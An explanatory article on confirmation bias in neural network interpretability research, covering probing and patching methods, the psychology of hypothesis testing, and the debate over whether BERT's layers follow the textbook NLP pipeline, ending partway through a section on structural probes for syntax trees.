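# Confirmation bias in neural network interpretability: when findings match what researchers expected

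## What does it mean for a finding to echo the researcher's theory?

Interpretability researchers study how neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, translation systems and image recognisers, work internally. Engineers use a training procedure to tune a network's very large number of adjustable numbers on examples, instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can simply read off from those numbers how the network does its work. Several of the best-known accounts from interpretability research describe something that people already had a theory of, such as the stages by which a linguistics textbook analyses a sentence, or the cells with which a rat's brain keeps track of position. Such a match may mean that training has produced the familiar structure, but it may also mean that the method of analysis would have produced the same picture from almost any network.

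Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. It makes it hard for researchers to notice whether a finding reflects what the model computes or what they expected to see. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists telling a model's real computations from "human-imposed narratives" as a key challenge. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) describes the field as arguably still "pre-paradigmatic", with work left to do on what counts as an explanation.

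### Networks, probes and circuits

A neural network processes its input in successive steps called layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers, combines them using values fixed in training, and passes new lists on. An activation is the list that the network computes at a given layer, for a whole input or for one word of it. GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it computes an activation of 768 numbers for each word at each layer, then predicts "Mary" as the next word.

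Suppose a researcher wants to know whether GPT-2 represents "Mary" as a name. The researcher collects activations for thousands of words, labels each word "name" or "other", and trains a small model, called a probe, to predict the label from the activation. If the probe does well on new words, the activations contain enough information to tell names from other words, though GPT-2 may not use it. Sometimes a single direction in the space of activations is enough, and the further an activation lies along it, the more likely the word is to be a name. Researchers call such a direction, or a single unit that behaves this way, a feature.

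Finding out what the model uses requires a causal intervention, in which a researcher changes an activation or removes a component and observes the effect on the output. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the sentence above and again on an altered version in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John". The researcher then copies one activation from the altered run into the original run. If the prediction shifts towards "John", that activation matters to the choice. In 2023, Wang and colleagues used experiments of this type to support their report of a circuit for the task. A circuit is a subset of a network's components said to carry out a particular behaviour.

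*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues had not stated the assumptions their causal claim depended on. A year later, Makelov and colleagues showed that a related technique, which patches only part of an activation, can produce "interpretability illusions", in which the patched direction may not be the one the behaviour depends on. Even an intervention can therefore succeed for a reason other than the one the researcher has in mind.

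### The psychology of confirmation bias

Psychologists use "confirmation bias" to mean building a one-sided case without noticing. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a long review of the experimental literature, contrasts this with the work of an attorney, who builds such a case knowingly. FORRT's current glossary entry, *Confirmation bias*, applies the term to how people recall information as well as how they search for and interpret it.

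The classic demonstration is *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960). Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a simple rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. He told them whether each triple fitted, and asked them to announce a rule only when they were highly confident. The rule was "numbers in increasing order". Six students got it right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule, most often "increasing intervals of two", and one announced nothing. The students who were wrong had proposed fewer than four triples on average, compared with eight for those who were right. Fifteen of the 22 had proposed no triple that conflicted with the ideas they had written down.

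Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of what is called confirmation bias is a "positive test strategy", the habit of testing a hypothesis on cases where it predicts success. A student who suspects that the rule in Wason's game is "increasing by two" tries 6, 8, 10. Positive tests like this can't reveal the mistake, because the true rule is "increasing" and every triple that increases by two also increases. Only a triple that doesn't fit the guess, such as 2, 4, 7, can reveal it. If the rule had been "three even numbers", the positive test 1, 3, 5 would have refuted the guess.

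Positive tests, which check cases where the hypothesis predicts the effect, are often sensible outside the laboratory. Suppose a researcher thinks that a unit in a language model responds to names. In a sample of 1,000 words, 100 are names and the unit responds to 100 words, but it misses 18 of the names and responds to 18 of the 900 other words. Testing a name exposes the error 18% of the time, while testing any other word exposes it only 2% of the time. Klayman and Ha showed that if the hypothesis and the phenomenon each cover the same share *p* of all cases, a positive test is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to reveal an error as a negative one, so positive tests are more likely to reveal errors whenever *p* is below one half.

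Researchers should therefore ask whether a test could have gone against their hypothesis. Training a probe to find syntax trees is a positive test of the hypothesis that a network represents them. It is a good test if networks without syntax trees would fail it. If nearly any network would pass, the result is weak evidence, like the triple 6, 8, 10 in Wason's 2-4-6 task, which fits the rule people guess but also fits many others.

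Motivated reasoning differs from all of this because it requires a person to want a particular answer. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished the goal of being accurate from "directional" goals, which are wishes to reach a certain conclusion. Kunda argued that people with a directional goal search their memory for beliefs and rules that would support the conclusion, and keep an "illusion of objectivity" because they do not see how the goal has influenced the search. They cannot believe just anything, because they still need a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. A scientist whose reputation rests on a theory has a directional goal.

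Motives may not be needed to explain the experiments. Kunda reported that critics had reinterpreted the older studies of motivated reasoning in terms of prior beliefs alone. Michel and Peters (2020), in *Confirmation bias without rhyme or reason*, collected evidence of the same one-sidedness in simple perception. People who first judge whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right of a marker, and then estimate the angle, exaggerate it in the direction they have just chosen. Rhesus monkeys also show the bias in judgements of confidence. Good intentions are a weak remedy for a habit this basic, and Kunda observed that wanting to be accurate helps only people who have a better method available and recognise it as better.

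*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven language models a version of Wason's game and found that they, too, often proposed triples that would confirm their guess. Prompts that encouraged them to try to refute it raised the average rate at which they discovered the rule from 42% to 56%. This matters for interpretability because researchers now use language models to write explanations of features.

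### What a successful test is worth

Probability theory makes the point about testing exact. Nickerson calls an observation diagnostic when it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, or the reverse. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule uses it to update belief:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a network contains some structure, and runs a test that succeeds 90% of the time if the structure exists and 80% of the time if it does not. If the test succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 90/80, or 1.125, and the probability that the structure exists rises only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), about 53%. If the test succeeded only 10% of the time when the structure was absent, the ratio would be 9 and a success would raise the probability to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%.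 The researcher would need 19 independent successes in a row to reach 90% with the first test.

The two tests look identical to someone who considers only the 90%. Nickerson reviews considerable evidence that people ask how well the data fit their own hypothesis but not how well they fit its rivals. *Fooling Ourselves* (Nuzzo, 2015) describes a British murder trial in which this mistake did great harm. A court convicted Sally Clark in 1999 of killing two infant sons after hearing that the chance of two cot deaths in one family was 1 in 73 million. The mathematician Ray Hill later estimated that double cot deaths occur in about 1 family in 297,000 and double murders by a parent in about 1 in 2.7 million, which makes two cot deaths about nine times as likely as two murders. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 2003 on other evidence.

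Prior belief also matters. A researcher who is 80% sure of the structure beforehand is 82% sure after a success on the weak test. The published result looks like strong support for the theory, even though the researcher had nearly all of that confidence before the experiment.

Safeguards in interpretability are meant to measure and lower how often an analysis succeeds when the structure is absent, which was 80% of the time in one case above and 10% in the other. The direct way to measure this rate is to run the same analysis on a null model, a comparison system that lacks the structure. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos make a closely related demand that interpretability claims be falsifiable.

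### Where expectation can enter a study

A researcher's expectations can raise that rate, or keep it out of sight, at several points between the first design and the published paper.

A probe can only sort what it finds into categories set beforehand by its training labels, so a probe for nouns and verbs will never reveal that the network sorts words along quite different lines. Nickerson notes that people come to treat a taxonomy invented for convenience as how the world is really structured, and look for confirmation of it more readily than for its limits. The claim that BERT, a language model from Google, works through the stages of a textbook pipeline in order started from the textbook's labels.

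Researchers also choose the metric and everything that goes with it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that they can adjust many reasonable-seeming choices until a pattern appears, without consciously fishing for one. If an analysis succeeds 10% of the time when the structure is absent, at least one of ten independent variants will succeed about 65% of the time, so reporting only the one that worked makes a strong test weak. Defensible choices can also lead to very different results. In an experiment described in *Many hands make tight work* (2015), Silberzahn and Uhlmann gave 29 research teams the same football data and asked whether referees show more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, with estimates ranging from a slight tendency in the opposite direction to a very large bias.

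Researchers also select which examples to show the reader. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studied explanations of the form "if this input had been different in this way, the model would have decided otherwise". Scores for the quality of the explanations did not reveal cherry-picking, because its effect was often smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Someone reading a paper with four striking examples is no better able to detect it.

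Researchers can make a similar error in good faith when they read plots. In experiments that Nickerson reviews, Chapman and Chapman paired drawings of human figures with statements about the people who drew them, arranging the pairs so that the two were unrelated. Participants still saw the relationships they expected. A researcher who hopes to find clusters in a scatter plot of activations could make the same mistake.

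A feature's name can also imply more than the evidence supports. A unit that responds to photographs of dogs may be responding to fur, but once a paper calls it a "dog detector", few readers will think to test it on other furry objects, such as rugs. Renaming the feature does not necessarily help. When one of Wason's students learned that "add two each time" was wrong, he or she proposed that the middle number was the mean of the other two, then that neighbouring numbers differed by the same amount, then that one always adds the same number. Wason thought that such students changed the description of a rule and believed they had changed the rule.

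Lastly, expectations can affect when researchers stop checking, and this is the point with the best evidence from working science. Nuzzo reports a study of three molecular-biology laboratories and 165 experiments. When results went against expectation, the scientists blamed the method in 88% of cases; they gave expected results little or no scrutiny. Feynman (1974), in *Cargo cult science*, described a similar pattern in measurements of the electron's charge. Robert Millikan's value was a little too low, and later measurements rose gradually over the years instead of going straight to the right figure, because physicists searched hard for errors when their value was far above Millikan's and less hard when it was close. In interpretability, researchers who stop early have often checked only one network. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) says that when researchers identify a circuit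 in GPT-2 Small, they typically do not know whether it exists in the larger GPT-2 Medium or in a copy trained from a different random starting point.

### Two cautions

A corrected finding does not prove that the researchers were biased, because an honest team can run the best test available at the time and still be wrong. The choice of test also does not reveal what a researcher was thinking. The psychologist Norman Wetherick raised this objection to Wason in 1962, pointing out that a student who proposes 3, 5, 7 may be hoping to confirm "increasing by two" or trying to eliminate "even numbers".

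The other caution is that an expected finding may be true. The history of the 1919 solar eclipse measurements illustrates both cautions. Two British expeditions photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun to measure how far gravity bends starlight. Einstein's general relativity predicted 1.75 arcseconds at the Sun's edge, twice the Newtonian value. Two data sets agreed with Einstein's prediction, and the astronomers discarded a third as defective. In 1980 the philosophers of science John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that the discarded data were as good as the rest and that the bias of Arthur Eddington, who led one of the expeditions, had decided the outcome. Later books repeated the accusation, and Nickerson's review describes the expedition as a case of considerable confirmation bias.

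In *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors*, Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020) reanalysed the measurements. They found that the 1919 analysis was sound and that Earman and Glymour had made the error. They also cite historical research by Daniel Kennefick, which showed that a Greenwich team under Frank Dyson, working separately from Eddington, decided to exclude the data. Some scholars still side with the critics. Support for the prediction does not depend on resolving this dispute, because astronomers who photographed the next available eclipse, in Australia in 1922, obtained a deflection that supported it.

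## Does BERT process language in the order of a textbook pipeline?

Textbooks on natural language processing (NLP) traditionally describe sentence analysis as a sequence of stages, from labelling single words to working out what pronouns refer to. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) reported that BERT represents these stages in roughly the textbook order, with the early stages in its lower layers and the later ones in its higher layers. Yet BERT had been trained only to fill in hidden words and to judge whether one sentence followed another. The claim soon became widely accepted among researchers and engineers who work with BERT, but later work supports only a looser version of it.

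### The classical pipeline

A traditional program analyses the sentence "Maria gave the old bicycle to Peter because he needed it" in stages. It first gives each word a part of speech, marking "gave" as a verb and "old" as an adjective. A parser then finds the grammatical structure. It may group words into phrases called constituents, such as the noun phrase "the old bicycle", or link pairs of words by dependencies, such as the one that makes "bicycle" the object of "gave". Another stage picks out named entities, here the people Maria and Peter. Semantic role labelling establishes who did what to whom, with Maria as the giver, the bicycle as the thing given and Peter as the recipient. Finally, coreference resolution connects "he" to Peter and "it" to the bicycle.

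The stages come in this order because each uses the results of earlier ones. A program that has not found the verb, for example, will struggle to find the giver. But the strict sequence was always something of an idealisation. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) point out in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* that the pioneers of machine translation took care to carry ambiguities forward from one stage to the next instead of settling them early. The strict pipeline became popular only in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and its supporters almost immediately began to excuse it as a convenient abstraction.

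### Two ways to measure order

Tenney and colleagues trained probes on the 24-layer version of BERT, leaving BERT unchanged. Each probe received the activations for one or two stretches of a sentence and predicted a label. For example, a coreference probe might receive the activations for "he" and "Peter" and predict whether the two words refer to the same person.

Six of the eight tasks correspond to the stages described above, counting constituents and dependencies separately. The other two concern meaning. Semantic proto-role labeling means identifying properties such as whether a participant acted deliberately, and relation classification means naming the connection between two nouns, such as cause and effect.

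One measure of order comes from a probe that has access to all the layers at once. During training the probe learns a weight for each layer, and it makes its prediction from the weighted sum:

mixed activation = γ × (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s₂₄h₂₄)

Here h₀ is the word's starting vector, before BERT has combined it with its neighbours, and h₁ to h₂₄ are its activations at the 24 layers. The weights s₀ to s₂₄ are positive and add up to 1, and γ is a scaling factor. The centre of gravity is the average layer under these weights:

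centre of gravity = 0·s₀ + 1·s₁ + 2·s₂ + … + 24·s₂₄

A probe that relied entirely on layer 5 would have a centre of gravity of 5, and one that weighted all layers equally would have a centre of gravity of 12.

The other measure uses a series of probes. One has access to layer 0 only, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on up to layer 24. The gain at a layer, written Δ, is the improvement in score when the probe gets access to that layer as well. The expected layer is the average layer weighted by these gains:

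expected layer = (1·Δ₁ + 2·Δ₂ + … + 24·Δ₂₄) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₂₄)

If the score rises by 6 points at layer 2 and by 2 points at layer 10, the expected layer is (2 × 6 + 10 × 2)/8, or 4. The centre of gravity indicates which layers a probe with access to every layer draws on, whereas the expected layer indicates how deep in the network the task becomes solvable.

### Results and stated limits

Tenney and colleagues obtained these values:

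| Task | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 3.39 | 11.68 |
| Constituents | 3.79 | 13.06 |
| Dependencies | 5.69 | 13.75 |
| Entities | 4.64 | 13.16 |
| Semantic roles | 6.54 | 13.63 |
| Coreference | 9.47 | 15.80 |
| Proto-roles | 9.93 | 12.72 |
| Relations | 9.40 | 12.83 |

The expected layers closely follow the textbook order. Parts of speech come first, the syntactic tasks soon after, and coreference and the other tasks about meaning last. The main exception is that entities come before dependencies, although the textbook puts them after parsing. The centres of gravity are much closer together than the expected layers. Parts of speech are still lowest and coreference highest, but the other six tasks lie within about one layer of each other.

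The pipeline hypothesis could have failed this test, since the formulas don't force parts of speech to come out before coreference. Tenney and colleagues were also more cautious in the paper than in its title. They called the analysis exploratory and noted that it covered a single model. They warned that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it, and that a probe may miss a pattern that is there.

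"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" also showed that the order holds only on average. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", probes on the lower layers labelled "Toronto" as a place. In higher layers, after the probes had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked", the label changed to an organisation, which is correct for a sports team. A strict pipeline would label the entity before assigning semantic roles and could not revise the label afterwards. The paper therefore describes a tendency across many sentences, which its title somewhat overstates.

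### Surface, syntax and meaning

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) reached a similar conclusion with simpler probes in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* They used the smaller, 12-layer BERT and trained a separate probe on each layer for ten tasks about whole sentences. Two surface tasks cover the sentence's length and which words it contains. Three syntactic tasks cover the depth of the syntax tree, the sequence of its topmost phrases, and whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. The five tasks labelled "semantic" cover the tense of the main verb, whether the subject is singular or plural, the same for the object, whether a noun or verb has been replaced with a random one, and whether two joined clauses have been swapped.

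Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT holds surface information in its bottom layers, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top. Their results support the claim about surface information, since the probes for sentence length and word content did best at layers 3 and 4. But the syntactic tasks peaked at layers 6, 7 and 9, and the semantic tasks at layers 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12, so only one semantic task peaked at a higher layer than all the syntactic ones. Some of the peaks are also very slight. Accuracy on tense stayed between 89.7% and 90.0% from layer 6 to layer 11, so the choice of a best layer for that task is close to arbitrary.

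Another experiment in the same paper does not fit the three-level picture well, because phrase type, a syntactic property, was clearest at the bottom. Jawahar and colleagues clustered phrases by their activations and checked how well the clusters matched grammatical types such as noun phrase and verb phrase. The match was best at layer 1, with a score of 0.38, and fell to 0.16 by layer 8.

Their experiment on subject–verb agreement suggests a different reason why some tasks need more layers. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", although the singular noun "cabinet" comes between them. A classifier using the activations at layer 1 chose the right form of the verb 91% of the time when there was no such distracting noun, but only 20% of the time when there were four. At layer 8 the figures were 96% and 45%. All these sentences pose the same grammatical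 problem, so the harder ones need more layers because of distance and distraction, not because they involve a higher linguistic level. Coreference often links words that are far apart, while the neighbouring words are usually enough to identify a part of speech. A network that used more layers for harder cases could therefore reproduce much of the textbook order without anything like the textbook stages.

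### The reanalysis

Both 2019 teams judged the order by looking at their tables and plots. Niu and colleagues applied statistical tests to the same results.

Niu and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare the linguistic level (surface, syntactic or semantic) of each of Jawahar and colleagues' ten tasks with the task's best layer. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 when every pair is in the opposite order to 1 when every pair is in the same order. It was 0.596 for all ten tasks and 0.269 without the two surface tasks. Niu and colleagues also assigned each task to a different layer, choosing the assignment with the best overall accuracy. τ was then 0.455 with the surface tasks and 0.049 without them. BERT's layers do separate surface properties from the rest, but these tasks give little reason to think that the layers separate syntax from meaning.

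Whether BERT seems to handle syntax before meaning depends partly on how three of the tasks are classified. A reviewer of the reanalysis doubted that tense and number belong under semantics, and Niu and colleagues agreed that they are arguably matters of syntax or word form. If tense, subject number and object number move to the syntactic group, τ rises from 0.269 to about 0.60, because the two remaining semantic tasks peak at layers 9 and 12. However, anyone who regrouped the tasks today would already know that this grouping favours the pipeline.

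Across the eight tasks of Tenney and colleagues, the expected layer correlated very strongly with the order of the tasks in the pipeline (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005), but the centre of gravity correlated only weakly (r = 0.319, p = 0.44). If the centre of gravity were unrelated to the pipeline order, a correlation at least this strong would still turn up by chance nearly half the time.

Proto-roles and relations cause most of that weakness. They come last in the order, but their centres of gravity are close to 12, the value for a probe that weights all layers equally. Among the other six tasks, the ones in a traditional pipeline, the correlation between centre of gravity and pipeline order is about 0.87. This favours the original claim, although six tasks is a small sample and the other two were excluded after the results were known.

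A more serious problem is that the expected layer is an average, so it doesn't show how the gains are distributed across layers. Suppose BERT resolves one task entirely at layer 12, and a second task half at layer 1 and half at layer 23. The expected layer is 12 for both, since (1 + 23)/2 = 12, yet BERT does nothing towards the second task at layer 12.

A high expected layer can mean that BERT solves a task in its late layers or that it works on the task in all of them. A task whose whole gain comes at layer 1 has an expected layer of 1, while a task with equal gains at all 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5. Niu and colleagues found that the tasks at the end of the pipeline also have the most evenly spread gains. The correlation between pipeline order and the unevenness of the gains was −0.869, almost as strong as the correlation between pipeline order and expected layer. They think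 the data fit a rival account equally well. In that account, surface, syntactic and semantic information run in parallel through all the layers, and the semantic information is more spread out.

The sizes of the gains also look unlike a pipeline. The largest gain came in the first four layers for all eight tasks, and at layer 1 for six of them. A large jump at layer 1 is expected in any task that needs context, because layer 0 contains no information about a word's neighbours. But a program that ran the textbook stages in order would make most of its progress on coreference after it had finished parsing.

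A probe with access to an extra layer has all the information it had before, so its score should never fall, but it often did. Tenney and colleagues attributed these negative gains to overfitting, meaning the probe learned accidental details of its training examples. Negative gains can make the expected layer misleading. For example, with gains of 4 points at layer 2 and 2 points at layer 10, and a loss of 1 point at layer 20, the formula gives (8 + 20 − 20)/5, or 1.6, which is lower than any layer at which the score improved.

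To avoid averaging, Niu and colleagues ranked the 24 layers by gain for each task and computed τ between that ranking and depth. All eight values were positive, from 0.659 for parts of speech to 0.261 for relations, so the larger gains tended to come in the lower layers for every task. The values still declined from earlier to later tasks in the pipeline (r = −0.793, p = 0.02). Some of the reported order therefore also appears with this method, though the spread of the gains follows the pipeline more closely than τ does. Niu and colleagues called the evidence for a pipeline "at best, inconclusive".

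They had to work from rankings because the original paper showed the gains only as unlabelled histograms. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a systematic review of research on what language models know about syntax, recommends reporting data in full.

### GridLoc

Niu and colleagues also built their own probe, GridLoc. It computes new weights for each sentence, unlike the all-layer probe of Tenney and colleagues, which uses the same weights for every sentence. GridLoc first weights the words at each layer, then weights the layers. These weights show where in the grid of words and layers the probe gets its information. To see how far the results depend on chance, Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc from 20 random starting points and recorded it after each of 30 rounds of training.

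On the ten tasks of Jawahar and colleagues, τ between linguistic level and the most heavily weighted layer was 0.503, and it fell to 0.134 without the surface tasks. This repeats the earlier result with a different kind of probe. The test used 600 records per task, but 30 records from one training run are not independent, so the result is less secure than it would be with 600 independent records.

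The preferred layer was also unstable. On the task about swapped words, its standard deviation across sentences was 2.16 layers in one run and 0.78 in another that differed only in its random starting point. The preferred word was much steadier. At almost every layer, the probe relied on the verb or an ending such as "-ed" to predict tense, and on the subject noun to predict the subject's number.

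The exception was tree depth, for which GridLoc gave prepositions the most weight at about layer 3 on average and nouns at about layer 7. The textbook pipeline handles parts of speech in a single stage, but here they were spread over several layers. Niu and colleagues concluded that BERT's organisation is linguistic but that depth alone does not describe it well.

GridLoc treats a high weight as a sign of importance, which other researchers dispute. Its experiments also did not include semantic roles or coreference, so they count against the three-level account of Jawahar and colleagues more directly than against the eight-task account.

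Niu and colleagues wrote that the 2019 studies seemed limited to "observational confirmations of what they sought to find". This fairly describes how the two teams read their results. Both expected a sequence, saw it in their figures and did not check whether difficulty or dispersion would explain the figures equally well. The criticism fits other parts of their work less well. Jawahar and colleagues also ran their probes on a randomised BERT for comparison. Tenney and colleagues printed the centre of gravity next to the expected layer even though it supported their conclusion less, and they published sentences in which the order broke down.

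### Models trained on shuffled sentences

If BERT does well because it has learned the textbook stages, a model trained on text without normal word order should do much worse, since a parser needs word order to tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They trained copies of it on books and Wikipedia with the words in every sentence randomly reordered. They then trained each copy further on ordinary sentences for particular tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another.

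The copy trained on fully shuffled sentences scored on average only 3.3 percentage points below the one trained on normal text. Sinha and colleagues inferred that the model succeeds mostly by learning which words tend to occur together, and that its success can be explained without assuming it rediscovered the textbook pipeline.

Sinha and colleagues also ran the ten tasks of Jawahar and colleagues on the models' final layer. The normally trained model was better than the shuffled model at detecting swapped words, at 82% against 58%, and at naming the topmost phrases of the syntax tree. It was worse at identifying the depth of the tree, at 36% against 40%, and the two were level on tense. The difference was much larger in a more direct test, in which they compared the probabilities that each model gave to the singular and plural forms of a verb. The normal model preferred the correct form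 91% of the time and the shuffled model 59%, where guessing would give 50%.

Several of the probes thus did not detect a large difference in grammatical ability. One reason may be that a probe can learn much of a task from its own training examples, an effect that control tasks measure. A probe for dependencies recovered 87% of the links from the normal model and 80% from a copy trained on words drawn at random by frequency instead of on sentences. The ten-task experiment shows that a good score on a syntactic probe is weak evidence that a model parses. It cannot show whether a shuffled model would also have displayed the textbook order, because Sinha and colleagues did not compare layers in it.

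In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) replied that the shuffled models had not lost word order entirely. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from the activations for two words in a normal sentence, which word came first. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80% of the time for the normal model and 72% for the shuffled one. For a model built with no way to represent position, it was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

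Part of the explanation is that Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before rare ones were split into pieces, a step in preparing text for models like RoBERTa. The pieces of a word therefore stayed together in the right order, and the model could learn from them that neighbouring positions belong together. In short sentences, some words also stay next to their original neighbours by chance. Even when Ravishankar and colleagues shuffled the pieces, a trace of order remained, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

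They also questioned the choice of tasks. The shuffled model was again only slightly worse on two more tasks, by 1.75 points on average, but it was 8.1 points worse on average on a group of tasks that depend more on context. One task in this group uses sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", where a reader has to know who did the explaining to work out who "he" is.

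The reply weakens the claim that word order hardly matters. It also shows that a shuffled model is an imperfect null model, because shuffling left some of the structure it was meant to remove. But the reply does not show that BERT processes language as a pipeline, since a model can encode rough word order without analysing sentences in stages. The gap on verb agreement also remains far larger than several of the probes suggested.

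### Other languages and later models

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) supports the pipeline. It applied the methods of Tenney and colleagues to BERTje, a Dutch model, and to a multilingual BERT trained on 104 languages, using Dutch data for part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing, entity recognition and coreference. Both models showed roughly the order that Tenney and colleagues had found in English. The part-of-speech and dependency results were also much the same on Wikipedia text as on news articles, so the pattern does not depend on one language or one collection of sentences.

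However, the replication has the same weaknesses as the original method. Some gains were again negative, and the weights were again spread over many layers. There was also little to measure for entities, because accuracy was between 97.9% and 99.1% at every layer.

De Vries and colleagues then examined one stage, part-of-speech tagging, in more detail. For 85% of the words in one test set, every probe on every layer of both models gave the right part of speech. They studied the 1,720 words on which at least one probe failed. Accuracy on small closed classes of words, such as pronouns and determiners, rose until about layer 6 and then levelled off. Nouns were easy to identify in the early layers, accuracy on verbs kept improving for several more layers, and adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify towards the top layers. Tagging as a whole was most accurate between layers 5 and 9 of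 12, although a textbook pipeline would finish it first. De Vries and colleagues concluded that the models behave like a pipeline across tasks but that the neat picture is "not completely correct".

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, examined whether newer models resemble BERT. They probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in six languages. Their probes predicted a word's lexical identity, which is the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share, and its inflection, such as the past tense that "walked" and "jumped" share.

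Linear probes identified dictionary forms best in the early layers, where they usually reached 80% to 100% accuracy, and did worse in deeper layers. In Turkish, accuracy fell from 95% to 25%. For inflection, however, linear probes scored between 90% and 100% at all depths in nearly every case.

A preprint of the study, with "Inflectional Morphology" in its subtitle, described the contrast between the two properties as extending the "hierarchical view" of language models beyond English. The current version, which Li and Subramani (2026) published at the conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, uses "Inflectional Features" instead. Its abstract does not mention a hierarchy and makes the narrower claim that inflection remains available throughout the models while lexical identity gradually gives way to compact representations that help with prediction. Neither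 version tests parsing, semantic roles or coreference, so the study cannot confirm that newer models go through the textbook stages in order, even though it includes far more models than the earlier work.

The steady accuracy on inflection does not refute a pipeline either. Later stages of a pipeline keep the results of earlier ones, so a property that the model established in its lowest layers could still be readable in its highest. English also shows much of its inflection in spelling, so a probe can learn from the form "walked" alone that the verb is in the past tense. The result does show that we cannot infer that a layer computes a property just because a probe can read the property there, since by that reasoning every layer would compute inflection.

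Li and Subramani also tried to change inflection by adding a vector to the activations, a technique known as steering. In models that strongly compress their activations in the middle layers, steering had less effect in those layers, although probes could still identify the inflection there with high accuracy. Li and Subramani measured the effect by how a classifier's predictions changed and did not examine the text the models generated, so the experiment does not show how much the models rely on the inflection information that the probes found.

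## Do language models contain syntax trees?

Jawahar and colleagues probed BERT for single facts about a sentence, such as the depth of its syntax tree. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for the whole tree. They reported that in BERT and in ELMo, a slightly older language model, the distances between words' activations match the distances between the words in the tree a linguist would draw. Neither model was trained on syntax trees. Later work has confirmed that a simple probe can recover much of the tree, but it is much less clear whether the recovered structure is independent of word meaning and word order, or whether the models use it.

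### Turning a tree into distances

A dependency tree links the words of a sentence in pairs. In "Birds near the house sing", "Birds" is the subject of "sing", "near" describes the birds, "house" completes the phrase that "near" begins, and "the" belongs to "house". Five words therefore need four links:

sing – Birds – near – house – the

The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "House" comes right before "sing" in the sentence but is three links away in the tree. The full set of distances is enough to rebuild the tree, because the linked pairs are exactly those at distance 1. The distances don't show which word in a linked pair governs the other or what kind of link joins them.

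A network has only a list of numbers for each word. Hewitt and Manning did not expect the raw distances between these lists to match the tree, since activations also carry information about meaning, spelling and position. They searched for a linear map, a matrix B that turns each activation h into a new list Bh in which only the syntax matters. The probe's distance between words i and j is

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

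To compute the squared distance between two words, one subtracts one word's activation from the other's, multiplies the difference by the matrix B, squares the resulting numbers and adds them up. Using squared distances lets a tree fit exactly into ordinary space. Suppose every link is a step of length 1, at right angles to all the others. Two words that are two links apart are then √2 apart by Pythagoras' theorem, so their squared distance is 2, which equals their distance in the tree. The same holds for any number of links.

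Training adjusts B and leaves the language model unchanged. Hewitt and Manning used the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences with linguists' annotations, and minimised this error, averaged over sentences of n words:

error = (1/n²) × sum over all pairs of |tree distance − probe distance|

Dividing by n² keeps long sentences from dominating, since they have many more pairs. The following distances are invented examples of what a trained probe might give for the sentence about the birds.

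| Pair | Tree distance | Probe distance |
|---|---|---|
| Birds – near | 1 | 0.9 |
| the – house | 1 | 1.1 |
| near – house | 1 | 1.2 |
| house – sing | 3 | 1.4 |
| Birds – sing | 1 | 1.6 |
| near – the | 2 | 1.8 |
| Birds – house | 2 | 2.1 |
| near – sing | 2 | 2.3 |
| Birds – the | 3 | 2.9 |
| the – sing | 4 | 3.2 |

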